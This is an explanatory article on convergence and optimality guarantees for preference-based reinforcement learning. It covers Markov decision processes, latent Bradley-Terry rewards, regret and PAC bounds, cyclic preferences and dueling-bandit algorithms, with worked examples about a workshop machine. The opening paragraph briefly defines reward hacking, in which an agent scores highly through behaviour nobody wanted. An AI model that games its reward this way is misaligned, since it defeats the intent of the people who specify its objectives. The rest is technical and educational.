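# Convergence and Optimality Guarantees for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning, and Their Dependence on Markov Environments and Hidden Rewards

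## What does a guarantee for learning from preferences say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that makes decisions) acts in an environment step by step and improves by trial and error. In its standard form, the environment returns a numerical reward after each action, and the agent tries to maximize the total. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead makes two runs, a person or some other judge compares them, and the agent learns only which was better. Engineers use this method when a good numerical reward is hard to write down, as in robotics, games, and the fine-tuning of large language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A badly written reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly through behaviour that nobody wanted.

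Theorists have proved that some algorithms that learn from preferences find an optimal or near-optimal policy. Each proof assumes a mathematical model of the environment and another of the judge who gives the preferences.

### A small environment

A state describes the environment at one moment, and an action is what the agent does there. For example, a workshop machine has two states, good and worn, and its operator has two actions, run and service. Running a good machine is equally likely to leave it good or worn. Running a worn machine leaves it worn, and the machine is always good after a service. Each episode starts with a good machine and ends after the operator has acted three times. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, so here H = 3. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as good, run, worn, service, good, run.

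This machine has the Markov property: the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of earlier events. It would lose the property if machines that had been serviced more often wore out faster. An environment with the Markov property whose state the agent can see is a Markov decision process (MDP). In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the underlying state is still Markov, but the agent receives only incomplete or noisy observations of it, like an operator who can hear the machine but not inspect it. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of a maze, where a door can look the same in many places and each place may require a different turn. In principle, one can always restore the Markov property by treating the entire past as the state, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

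A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a general policy may use the whole history. The value of a policy is its expected total reward. Suppose running a good machine earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Then "always run" has value 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75, while "run when good, service when worn" has value 2.25, the highest of any policy.

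### One round

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed to be the first guarantee in this field on regret, the value lost while learning. Their protocol is the usual one. In each round, the learner picks two policies, runs each for one episode and shows the two trajectories to the judge. The judge returns one bit indicating which trajectory it prefers, and the learner updates its estimates before picking the next pair.

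The single bit from a comparison does not show which steps decided it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. It also reflects the two trajectories rather than the policies that produced them. In the workshop, "always run" is the worse policy, yet it earns more than the better one in almost 19 rounds out of 100 because its machine happens not to wear. The judge may also make mistakes.

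Judges can compare single actions or single states instead of whole trajectories. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes whole trajectories as the most common choice, because experts find complete outcomes easy to assess. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) lets the learner submit only trajectories it has produced, since people may be unable to judge artificial ones such as random pixels. This restriction matters for the mathematics because the learner has to reach a distant state before it can get feedback about it.

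### Where the bit comes from

Nearly all of the theory assumes a latent reward, a numerical reward function that generates the preferences but that the learner never sees. This reward is usually additive, meaning that the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its steps. In the version that Novoseller and colleagues use, each state-action pair has its own fixed reward, so to learn the judge's taste, the learner needs to estimate only a short list of numbers (four for the workshop).

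A link function σ then turns a difference in total reward into a probability:

P(trajectory 1 beats trajectory 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two totals. The function σ must never decrease, and σ(x) + σ(−x) must equal 1, so that two equally good trajectories each win half the time. Three links recur in the literature. For the linear one, the table takes c = 1/6, the largest slope that keeps every probability in the workshop between 0 and 1.

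| Link | σ(x) | Difference of 1 | Difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 1 if x > 0, 0 if x < 0, 1/2 at a tie | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 1/2 + cx | 0.667 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry (logistic) | 1/(1 + exp(−x)) | 0.731 | 0.953 |

Two trajectories illustrate the middle column. The one above (good, run, worn, service, good, run) earns 2, and an unlucky one from the other policy (good, run, worn, run, worn, run) earns 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge prefers the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731, and so picks the worse one about 27 times in 100.

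Researchers choose a link for mathematical convenience at least as much as for psychological reasons. Novoseller and colleagues prove their theorem for the linear link, which makes the average answer a linear function of the unknown rewards, so ordinary regression tools apply. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) covers the one-state version of the problem and says that Yue and Joachims used the logistic link there in 2009. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) still uses a latent utility and the Bradley-Terry model.

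### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 5 to the reward of every step in the workshop raises the total for each three-step trajectory by 15. The differences between trajectories stay the same, and so do the preference probabilities, so no number of comparisons can reveal the added 5. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard algorithms such as Q-learning therefore do not carry over directly. They estimate the long-run reward that follows each action, and the learner cannot estimate that quantity without bias if any offset fits the data equally well.

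Even unlimited preference data can leave more than a constant shift in the reward undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises this ambiguity for endless trajectories with a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. One can assign every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, these changes cancel except for −Φ(starting state). If Φ is the same in all starting states, the total reward of every complete trajectory changes by the same amount, so the judge's answers do not change. Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to exactly this operation and arbitrary rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach. If the judge also compares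 fragments of different lengths, even the ambiguity from Φ disappears, because a bonus on every step favours the longer fragment.

None of this hurts a learner that only has to find a best policy for the same environment, since all the rewards that fit the data have the same best policies. That stops being true when the judge makes no errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends on the difference in total reward between two trajectories, so errors carry information about the size of that difference, while error-free judgments reveal only which trajectory has the higher reward.

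Suppose three trajectories have rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the agent must choose between getting the middle one for certain and a gamble that gives the top one with probability 0.3 and the bottom one otherwise. The gamble has expected reward 0.9, so the certain option is better. If the top trajectory were worth 4, the gamble would have expected reward 1.2 and would be better. Noiseless comparisons are identical in both cases. Noisy comparisons can also be identical if the learner does not know the link, because a second link could assign to the differences 1, 3 and 4 the same probabilities that the first assigns to 1, 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that an unknown link can leave the best policy undetermined even when only two candidate links remain.

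### Existence and learning

An existence guarantee is a theorem that some policy is at least as good as every other. It need not provide a method for finding that policy. A learning guarantee is a theorem that a particular algorithm gets close to a best policy, with a bound on the resources it needs. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) focuses on existence because it determines whether the learning problem has a well-defined solution. In a finite MDP with a latent reward, a best policy always exists, and papers on learning seldom discuss this. With other kinds of preferences, a best policy may not exist.

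The weakest learning guarantee is asymptotic consistency, which means that the learner's policies converge to an optimal policy as the number of rounds goes to infinity. It doesn't bound the learner's performance after any finite number of rounds. Xu and colleagues criticize the 2019 theorem on these grounds, because its regret rate holds only once the estimates of rewards and transitions have converged. They argue that this could take time exponential in H.

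A regret bound limits the total value a learner loses by playing policies worse than the best one. If V* is the value of a best policy, the regret after T rounds is the sum over those rounds of V* minus the value of the policy played. Preference learners play two policies a round, so the usual measure is dueling regret, which adds up 2V* − V(first policy) − V(second policy). Here T counts rounds, but some papers use it to count episodes or single time steps, so comparing their formulas can mislead. Some bounds hold on average over the randomness in a run, and others hold with high probability. The bound by Novoseller and colleagues is Bayesian, meaning that it also averages over environments and rewards drawn from a prior distribution.

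A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, as √T does. Regret per round then tends to zero, and a policy picked at random from those played in the first T rounds has a small expected shortfall when T is large. But the learner may never stop making bad choices. A workshop learner could play the best policy twice in every round except rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it plays the worst policy twice (service at every step, value 0). After 10,000 rounds it would have had 100 bad rounds and a dueling regret of 450, or 0.045 per round, and this average would keep falling even though the bad rounds never end. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove that algorithms with small regret can behave this way, which matters when each round is the treatment of a patient.

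The third form concerns the final policy. An algorithm has an (ε, δ) guarantee, or is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), if with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a policy whose value is within ε of V* after a stated number of episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of learning from visible rewards, finds that the number of episodes usually grows like (1/ε²) log(1/δ). Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the number of episodes, while cutting the risk of failure from 10% to 0.1% only triples it. Preference learning requires both steps in the environment and comparisons, which Xu and colleagues count separately because human answers often cost more than exploration.

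Dann and colleagues use a slightly different PAC criterion, which limits the number of episodes in which the learner falls short by more than ε. They show that even with one state and two actions, no algorithm can have both a finite limit on such episodes for small ε and sublinear expected regret on every problem. To stop making mistakes, a learner must eventually give up on one of the actions, and that action may be the better one. They propose uniform PAC, which requires the limit to hold for all ε at once with high probability. Uniform PAC implies convergence to best policies and a high-probability regret bound, but it still conflicts with sublinear expected regret.

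### The usual assumptions

In 2023, Colaço Carr and colleagues observed that the existing results for preference-based reinforcement learning assumed a Markov process and an underlying reward. They called the reward assumption unrealistic and hard to verify. The full list of standard assumptions has six entries, and a given theorem may need only some of them.

- Observed state: the agent sees the true state at every step. Hidden states call for other methods.
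- Markov transitions: the next state depends only on the current state and action. The workshop has 64 deterministic Markov policies. If the choice could depend on every conceivable sequence of past states and actions, there would be more than four trillion.
- Latent reward: one numerical function lies behind all the judge's answers. This rules out a judge who on the whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
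- Additive reward: the total is a sum over steps. A judge who cares whether the machine was *ever* serviced breaks this assumption, because no fixed reward for single steps captures "at least once".
- Known link: the learner knows how differences in reward become probabilities. Wang and colleagues also require the link to have a slope above some positive minimum over the whole range of possible differences.
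- Bounded reward: rewards lie in a known range, often between 0 and 1 per step. For the logistic link this secures the minimum slope. Its slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 but about 0.00005 at a difference of 10, where the judge is practically certain and the answers contain almost no information about whether the true difference is 10 or 11.

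## When is there a best policy to find?

Backward induction is the usual way to prove that a best policy exists for an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a fixed horizon and a reward. The proof starts at the last step and works towards the first. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) traces the method to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies.

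### From the last step to the first

In the workshop, the operator's last action affects nothing afterwards, so only its immediate reward matters. That reward is 1 for running a good machine and 0 for anything else. At step 2, the operator adds the reward for that step to the expected reward from the best last action. Running a good machine earns 1 now and leaves it good half the time, so its total is 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5. Servicing it earns 0 now and 1 at the last step. The table gives the expected reward from each step to the end of the episode if the operator acts optimally afterwards.

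| Step | Good, run | Good, service | Worn, run | Worn, service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

At each step, the best action for each machine is the one with the larger number. The 2.25 at step 1 confirms that no policy has a higher value than "run when good, service when worn". Both actions earn 0 with a worn machine at step 3, so more than one policy is best.

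For a general MDP, let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that s′ comes next. Set V(s) = 0 after the last step, and for h = H, H − 1, …, 1 define

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′), summed over all next states s′,

Vₕ(s) = the largest Qₕ(s, a) over all actions a.

Let π* be the policy that always takes an action with the largest Qₕ(s, a). We claim that, whatever happened earlier, the expected total reward from state s at step h onward is at most Vₕ(s) under any policy and exactly Vₕ(s) under π*.

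The claim is true after the last step, because no reward remains. Suppose it is true from step h + 1 onwards. A policy that takes action a in state s at step h receives r(s, a) and moves to some state s′, where the expected remaining reward is at most Vₕ₊₁(s′). Its expected total is therefore at most Qₕ(s, a), which is at most Vₕ(s). A policy that chooses at random gets a weighted average of such totals, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Since π* takes the action with the largest Qₕ(s, a) and continues optimally, it reaches Vₕ(s). Repeating the argument back to step 1 proves the claim for the whole episode.

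This result depends on several of the usual assumptions. Because transitions are Markov, the same value Vₕ₊₁(s′) applies to every history that leads to s′. Because rewards are additive, what the agent has already earned does not affect what it should do next. The agent must also see the state to follow π*. Finally, a finite set of actions always has a best member. If there were infinitely many actions and action n earned 1 − 1/n, no action would be best, because action n + 1 would always earn more than action n.

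The resulting policy is deterministic and Markov, so randomness and memory bring no advantage. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) includes a computer-checked proof of this finite-horizon result, and *CertRL* (2020) proves a version in the proof assistant Coq. The best action can depend on the step as well as the state, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out. If a service cost 0.1, the operator should service a worn machine at step 2 but not at step 3, because there would be no time left to benefit.

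### What preference papers take from this proof

Most papers on preference-based learning rely on this result and prove only that an algorithm can learn the policy. Novoseller and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest expected latent reward and note that dynamic programming (the term for calculations like the one above) finds it once the transitions and rewards are known. The learner must estimate both well enough to find that policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar assumption in applied work, usually unstated, that the learned reward has the same optimal policy as the true one.

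Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, have to assume more because they let the reward be any function of the whole trajectory. They assume that one deterministic policy, using only the state and the step, is optimal from every state at every step. They warn that without a condition like this, the number of samples needed to learn the best policy may grow exponentially with the horizon.

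If there is a latent reward, a best policy therefore exists regardless of the comparisons. But the comparisons may still favour another policy, because a policy's value is an average over many trajectories and the judge sees only one trajectory from each policy.

### Higher value, fewer wins

The probability that policy π₁ beats policy π₂ is the average of the judge's preference probability over the trajectories that the two policies produce:

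P(π₁ beats π₂) = E[σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are independent trajectories from π₁ and π₂, and E denotes the expected value. A policy that beats every other with probability above one half is a Condorcet winner, a term from the theory of voting. According to *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017), most approaches at that time compared policies by which one more often produced the preferred trajectory.

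Xu and colleagues give an example in which this criterion and value rank two policies differently. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the other always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the value of the second, but a judge who makes no errors prefers its trajectory only 10% of the time.

The disagreement can be even more extreme. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky one earns D with probability 1/D and slightly less than 1 otherwise. If D is 100 and the risky action otherwise earns 0.9, its expected reward is 1.891, but it wins only 1% of noiseless comparisons with the safe action. As D grows, its share of wins approaches zero, while its expected reward stays near 1.9.

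Majority preference can also favour a policy with rare disasters. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example in which one action always earns 0, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. The second action has an expected reward of −1.1 but wins nine comparisons out of ten, so a learner that reinforces the more frequent winner moves towards it. A learner that sees the rewards can make the same mistake. Yu also ran a version of GRPO, a training method that rescales the rewards within each group of samples, and it chose the worse action in all 20 runs.

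Both kinds of error arise because a noiseless comparison records which trajectory won but not by how much. Zhang and colleagues address this by showing the judge a batch of M trajectories from each side and asking which batch has the higher average reward. In the example with D = 100, the risky batch wins if it contains at least one trajectory worth 100, unless the batches are very large. The chance of this passes one half at M = 69. As the batches grow, their averages approach the true values, so the best action eventually wins.

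They argue that judging batches of manageable size is not essentially harder than judging single trajectories. That seems optimistic for this example. A judge would have to notice one excellent run among 69 and give it enough weight to offset 68 slightly inferior ones, which is close to supplying a numerical reward.

### Cycles between policies

Pairwise majorities can also fail to produce any winner. Xu and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that noiseless comparisons of trajectories can make preferences between policies cyclic. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a neat example based on a well-known puzzle about dice. Each of three policies earns one of three returns (total rewards) with equal probability:

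- Policy A earns 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy B earns 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy C earns 3, 5 or 7.

A and B have nine equally likely pairs of returns. A wins with 2 against 1, with 4 against 1, and with 9 against all three of B's returns, which makes five wins out of nine. B also beats C with probability 5/9, as C does A. A learner that kept only the winner of each match could cycle through A, B and C forever.

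All three policies have value 5, but the cycle can also occur when their values differ. Changing A's best return from 9 to 90 raises its value to 32 without changing the result of any noiseless comparison, so C still beats A with probability 5/9. In the example Xu and colleagues use in their proof, the policies have values 0.208, 0.02 and 0.3, and the policy with value 0.3 loses to the one with value 0.208 in 52% of comparisons.

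Xu and colleagues say their result shows that a unique optimal policy may not exist. This is true if "optimal" means winning a majority against every rival, which would make the policy a Condorcet winner. But their example is an MDP with a latent reward, so backward induction applies and some policy has the highest value. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* makes the narrower claim that "preferred more often" does not always define an optimum. When there is no Condorcet winner, one can use a von Neumann winner instead. This is a policy, possibly randomised, that no other policy beats with probability above one half, but it does not necessarily have the highest value.

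### Does a noisy judge help?

Bradley-Terry answers carry information about the size of differences, but this does not guarantee that the policy with the higher value wins. Suppose a risky policy earns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and a safe one always earns 0.5. The risky policy has value 1, twice that of the safe one. Its probability of winning is

0.1 × σ(9.5) + 0.9 × σ(−0.5) = 0.1 × 0.99993 + 0.9 × 0.378 = 0.44.

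This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A difference of 0.5 moves the probability 0.122 away from an even chance. A difference of 9.5 is 19 times as large but moves it only about four times as far, since no probability can exceed 1. The rare large win therefore counts for too little against the frequent small losses.

Cycles also remain when the Bradley-Terry model replaces the noiseless judge. A then beats B with probability 0.503, B beats C with probability 0.530, and C beats A with probability 0.530.

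The ranking of policies depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing all the rewards in the risky example by 10 raises the risky policy's chance of winning to 0.511, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences. A judge who makes more errors can therefore rank policies more accurately. If every total reward lies between 0 and 1, the curve stays within 0.019 of a straight line with slope 1/4, so a policy whose value is higher by more than 0.076 always wins a majority. Policies with closer values can still be ranked in the wrong order. For example, a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has a higher value than one that always earns 0.095, but its chance of winning is 0.4998.

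None of this arises when the agent can choose the outcome directly. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that with one step, Bradley-Terry preferences, and a model that can produce any response, the responses with the highest reward also have the highest win rate against any distribution of opponents. An agent in an MDP can usually choose only a probability distribution over trajectories.

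Munos and colleagues show that such a restriction can make the two standards disagree again. Three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards 0, log 9 and log 2. If the agent can choose freely, the one worth log 9 = 2.197 is best by either standard. Now suppose it must choose the response worth 0 exactly twice as often as the one worth log 9. Mixing only those two gives an average reward of 0.732, more than the 0.693 from always choosing the third, but the third beats the mixture with probability 50/99. An action with random results restricts the agent in the same way, because the agent cannot choose the good result without risking the bad one.

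### Why a linear link works

With a linear link, the preference probability is 1/2 + c(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)). An average of differences is the difference of the averages, so

P(π₁ beats π₂) = 1/2 + c(V(π₁) − V(π₂)).

Of two policies, the one with the higher value is always more likely to win, no matter how its rewards are spread over trajectories. There can therefore be no cycles, and a policy with the highest value beats every policy with a lower one.

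No other shape of link guarantees this in every environment. Let g(x) = σ(x) − 1/2 be the distance from an even chance, and suppose g(x)/x is smaller than g(y)/y for some positive x and y. Compare a policy that always earns 0 with one that earns x with probability p and loses y otherwise. For some p, the expected gain px is slightly larger than the expected loss (1 − p)y, but p·g(x) is still smaller than (1 − p)·g(y). The second policy then has the higher value but loses most comparisons. Only a constant ratio g(x)/x avoids this problem, so the link must be a straight line.

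A linear link can cover only a limited range of reward differences, however, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Novoseller and colleagues therefore restrict differences in total reward to the range from −1/(2c) to 1/(2c). In the risky example, total rewards range from 0 to 10, so c can be at most 0.05, and at that value the risky policy wins with probability 0.525. If we keep the slope of 1/6 from the workshop and cut the line off at 0 and 1, the link is no longer linear, and the risky policy's chance of winning drops to 0.475.

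The range limit means that the judge must be very unreliable when episodes are long. With step rewards between 0 and 1, total rewards can differ by as much as H, so c can be at most 1/(2H). At H = 100, a trajectory that earns one unit more than another wins with probability at most 0.505, and it takes tens of thousands of comparisons to tell this from an even chance. The linear model is wrong for any judge who does better than this on easy cases, as most people surely could.

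Xu and colleagues tested their own method with a linear link of slope 0.01 on a small grid where the highest possible total reward was 2/3, so the best trajectory beat one that earned nothing only about 50.7% of the time. Their method had clearly outperformed two others on this grid under Bradley-Terry preferences, but with the linear link it did only about as well as the other two. Xu and colleagues suggest that noise may be the reason.

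*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) avoids the limit by replacing probabilities with preference margins, which can be any real number. If the margin between two state-action pairs is the difference in their rewards, a policy is optimal for the average margin exactly when it is optimal for the average reward. Margins require feedback on how much better one option is than the other, which a single bit does not provide.

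### The condition that Xu and colleagues impose

Instead of fixing a link, Xu and colleagues assume directly that comparisons between policies agree with value. Write φₛ(π₁, π₂) for the probability that π₁ beats π₂ when both start from state s, minus 1/2. Their Assumption 1 is that there is a constant C₀ > 0 such that

φₛ(π₁, π₂) ≥ C₀ (V(π₁, s) − V(π₂, s))

for every state s and every pair of policies for which π₁ has the higher value from s. A small advantage in value may produce a small advantage in comparisons, but the second must be at least a fixed fraction of the first. The policy with the highest value is then the Condorcet winner, unless several policies tie for it.

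The condition has to hold from every state because the algorithms use backward induction with comparisons instead of numbers. Starting from the last step, they compare the actions at each state and keep the winner. If they kept the wrong action at a late step, all comparisons at earlier steps would use trajectories that end badly.

Their Proposition 2 gives two cases in which the assumption holds. In the first, the link is linear and C₀ is its slope. In the second, transitions are deterministic and the judge picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half, regardless of how much better it is. Each deterministic policy then produces a single trajectory from a given state, so comparing two policies' trajectories is the same as comparing the policies' values.

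Xu and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to randomised policies, but the deterministic case needs some care. Even in a deterministic environment, a policy that randomises between a trajectory worth 1 and one worth 0 can recreate the original problem. If it earns 1 a tenth of the time, its expected reward is 0.1, yet it loses most of its comparisons with a policy that always earns 0.01. The best deterministic policy still avoids this problem, because no trajectory earns more than the one it produces.

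They also say that Assumption 1 holds under many comparison models, including Bradley-Terry. This is correct if the model applies to policies, so that π₁ beats π₂ with probability σ(V(π₁) − V(π₂)). If values lie between 0 and 1, C₀ = 0.23 is small enough to satisfy the assumption. The assumption can fail if the judge applies the model to single trajectories, as the example with 0.095 shows.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues generated the judge's answers by applying Bradley-Terry to trajectories, including in environments with random transitions. Their theorem does not cover all such cases. The method still outperformed two earlier ones by a wide margin in the random environments, which suggests that it can work even when the theorem's assumptions are moderately violated. On the deterministic grid, with an almost noiseless judge, it nearly always found the exact optimal policy,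 as expected from Proposition 2.

### Averaging preferences or comparing averages

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use both versions of the Bradley-Terry model. Their equation 1 applies it to trajectories and describes the judge's actual answers. Their equation 2 defines a preference between policies by putting the expected scores into the link:

P(π₁ beats π₂) = σ(V(π₁) − V(π₂)).

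For the risky policy worth 1 and the safe one worth 0.5, this gives σ(0.5) = 0.622. Averaging the judge's answers over trajectories gives 0.44. The two numbers would agree if the link were linear, but with a logistic link they can fall on opposite sides of one half, as they do here.

Pacchiano and colleagues use equation 2 to show that two ways of measuring regret, by scores and by preferences, are interchangeable. Because σ is increasing, the policy with the highest score also does best in preferences. When the features and weights that determine the scores have length at most 1, regret measured in preferences is between about 0.13 and 0.5 times regret measured in scores. These results concern the preferences that equation 2 defines, and do not imply that the best policy would win most comparisons if someone ran it repeatedly against its rivals and counted the judge's answers.

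Their algorithm does not need it to win. The algorithm estimates the weights from the trajectory comparisons by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable, and then works with the estimated scores.

### Which results need the best policy to win?

Learning methods divide according to whether they follow the winners of comparisons or use the comparisons to estimate a reward.

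| Source | Use of comparisons | Must the best policy win? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Contests between actions at each state | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Contests between batches of trajectories | Yes, at the chosen batch size |
| Yu | Reinforces actions that win more often | Yes |
| Novoseller and colleagues | Estimate a reward for each state-action pair | No, though the linear link ensures it |
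| Pacchiano and colleagues | Estimate a score for whole trajectories | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Estimate rewards through a known link | No |

In the risky example, a method of the second kind can succeed even though the majority prefers the wrong policy. From many Bradley-Terry answers, the learner finds that a trajectory worth 0 beats one worth 0.5 about 37.8% of the time, and inverting the link gives a difference of −0.5. The judge almost always prefers the trajectory worth 10 to the one worth 0.5, and the learner knows from the environment that the trajectory worth 10 occurs a tenth of the time. To rank the risky policy first, the learner only needs to establish that the difference between these two trajectories is above 4.5, not that it is exactly 9.5. A difference above 4.5 means that the judge prefers the trajectory worth 0.5 less than 1.1% of the time. About 270 answers in a row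 without such an error would establish this with 95% confidence.

This calculation requires the learner to use the correct link. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model but answers one question in ten at random, and the learner does not account for this. The trajectory worth 10 then beats the one worth 0.5 only 95% of the time, so the learner infers a difference of 2.94 instead of 9.5. For the trajectory worth 0, it infers a difference of −0.45 instead of −0.5. The estimated advantage of the risky policy is 0.1 × 2.94 − 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.11, so the learner chooses the safe policy, however much data it collects from matches between the two policies.

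## What has been proved when there is only one state?

With a single state and a single step, a policy is just a choice among K options. In each round, the learner picks two options, possibly the same one twice, and sees which one wins. This is the dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner picks one option per round and sees its numerical reward. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, was motivated by search engines, where the options are K ways of ranking results. The engine mixes the results of two rankings into one list, and the user's clicks show which ranking was better.

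Let pᵢⱼ be the unknown probability that option i beats option j, and let εᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ − 1/2 be the gap between them. The Condorcet winner is the option with a positive gap over every other option. The regret of a round is the average of the Condorcet winner's gaps over the two options compared (some papers use the sum). Regret is zero only when the learner compares the Condorcet winner with itself, which gives the learner no new information.

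### Two conditions on the gaps

The earliest guarantees assume that the options have an order from best to worst, and that any three options i, j and k in that order satisfy two conditions:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: εᵢₖ ≥ max(εᵢⱼ, εⱼₖ). The best of the three beats the worst at least as often as either of them beats or loses to the middle one.
- Stochastic triangle inequality: εᵢₖ ≤ εᵢⱼ + εⱼₖ. The gap between the best and the worst is at most the sum of the two smaller steps.

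Suppose options A, B and C have latent utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.622 each, and A beats C with probability 0.731. The probability for A over C exceeds 1/2 by 0.231. This is more than the excess of 0.122 for each of the other two pairs and less than their sum, 0.244, so both conditions hold. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C more than half the time.

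The same is true for any fixed utilities under this model. A larger difference in utility gives a higher probability of winning, which implies the first condition. The logistic curve flattens as the difference grows, so the gap for two steps together is at most the sum of their separate gaps, which implies the second.

### Eliminating options one by one

Interleaved Filter, the method of Yue and colleagues, needs to know the number of rounds T in advance. It works as follows.

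1. Pick an option at random as the candidate.
2. Let the candidate duel each remaining option in turn, again and again. After t duels against one opponent, the candidate's share of wins has a margin of error of √(log(1/δ)/t), where δ = 1/(TK²).
3. Drop an opponent once the candidate's share of wins against it exceeds 1/2 by more than the margin.
4. If the candidate's share against some opponent falls below 1/2 by more than the margin, that opponent becomes the new candidate. Drop the old candidate and every option that was losing to it, even narrowly. Start counting again.
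5. When one option remains, play it against itself until round T.

With T = 10,000 and the three options above, the margin falls below 0.231 after about 214 duels and below 0.122 after about 761. If A is the first candidate, the search takes about 214 duels against C and 761 against B, or about 975 in total. If B is the first candidate, both of its matches have a gap of 0.122, so the search takes about 1,520 duels.

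The regret bound comes from multiplying the number of duels in a match by the regret per duel. Let ε be the gap between the best option and the second best. When the gap is ε, a match takes at most about (log T)/ε² duels and each duel adds about ε regret, so the match adds about (log T)/ε. A match with a wider gap adds more regret per duel but ends sooner. The triangle inequality bounds the regret from the second option in each duel.

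In the worst case, each new candidate is equally likely to be any option better than the last, so the number of candidates grows like log K. If every candidate had to face all the others, there would be about K log K matches. The extra elimination in step 4 reduces this to order K, because an option worse than the candidate has at least an even chance of being behind it when the candidate is beaten. This step is unlikely to drop an option better than the new candidate, because strong transitivity implies that such an option would beat the old candidate at least as often as the new one does, so it would be unlikely to be behind.

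The expected regret of Interleaved Filter is therefore of order (K/ε) log T. Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses problems in which all gaps equal ε. An algorithm that keeps its regret low on all of these problems must rule out each of the other K − 1 options as the best. This takes on the order of (log T)/ε² duels per option, and each duel adds regret of order ε.

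Knockout tournaments can do much worse by this measure. If two poor options are almost equally good, a tournament may spend an enormous number of duels deciding between them, and each duel adds to the regret. Tournaments suit the PAC goal better, because it counts every comparison equally. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* lists several tournaments that find a near-best option or ranking under the same two conditions.

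### When real preferences break the conditions

Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, estimated the gaps εᵢⱼ between six ranking functions on a working search engine for research papers. Function A led B by 0.05 and D by 0.04, but B led D by 0.06. Strong transitivity would require A to lead D by at least 0.06. They therefore assume only that γε₁ₖ ≥ max(ε₁ⱼ, εⱼₖ), where option 1 is the best and γ ≥ 1 measures the size of the violation. In this example, γ = 1.5.

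They say that these data still satisfy the triangle inequality, but the published numbers violate it. A leads E by 0.11, which is more than the sum of A's lead over C (0.05) and C's lead over E (0.01). This does not undermine the method, because their results, they note, extend to a weaker triangle inequality with its own constant.

Beat the Mean repeatedly takes the option with the fewest recorded duels, rather than a current candidate, and matches it against a random member of the remaining set. Each option's win rate therefore estimates how it does against the average opponent. When the lowest win rate is clearly below the highest, the method drops the option with the lowest and deletes the duels against it. Its regret is of order (γ⁷K/ε) log T with high probability.

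Interleaved Filter can fail in this setting. In simulations with 500 options, its regret began to grow faster than the number of options once γ reached about 1.3, while Beat the Mean remained stable. This happens because each candidate may lose clearly only to the option ranked just above it, so the method may have to try nearly all 500 as candidates.

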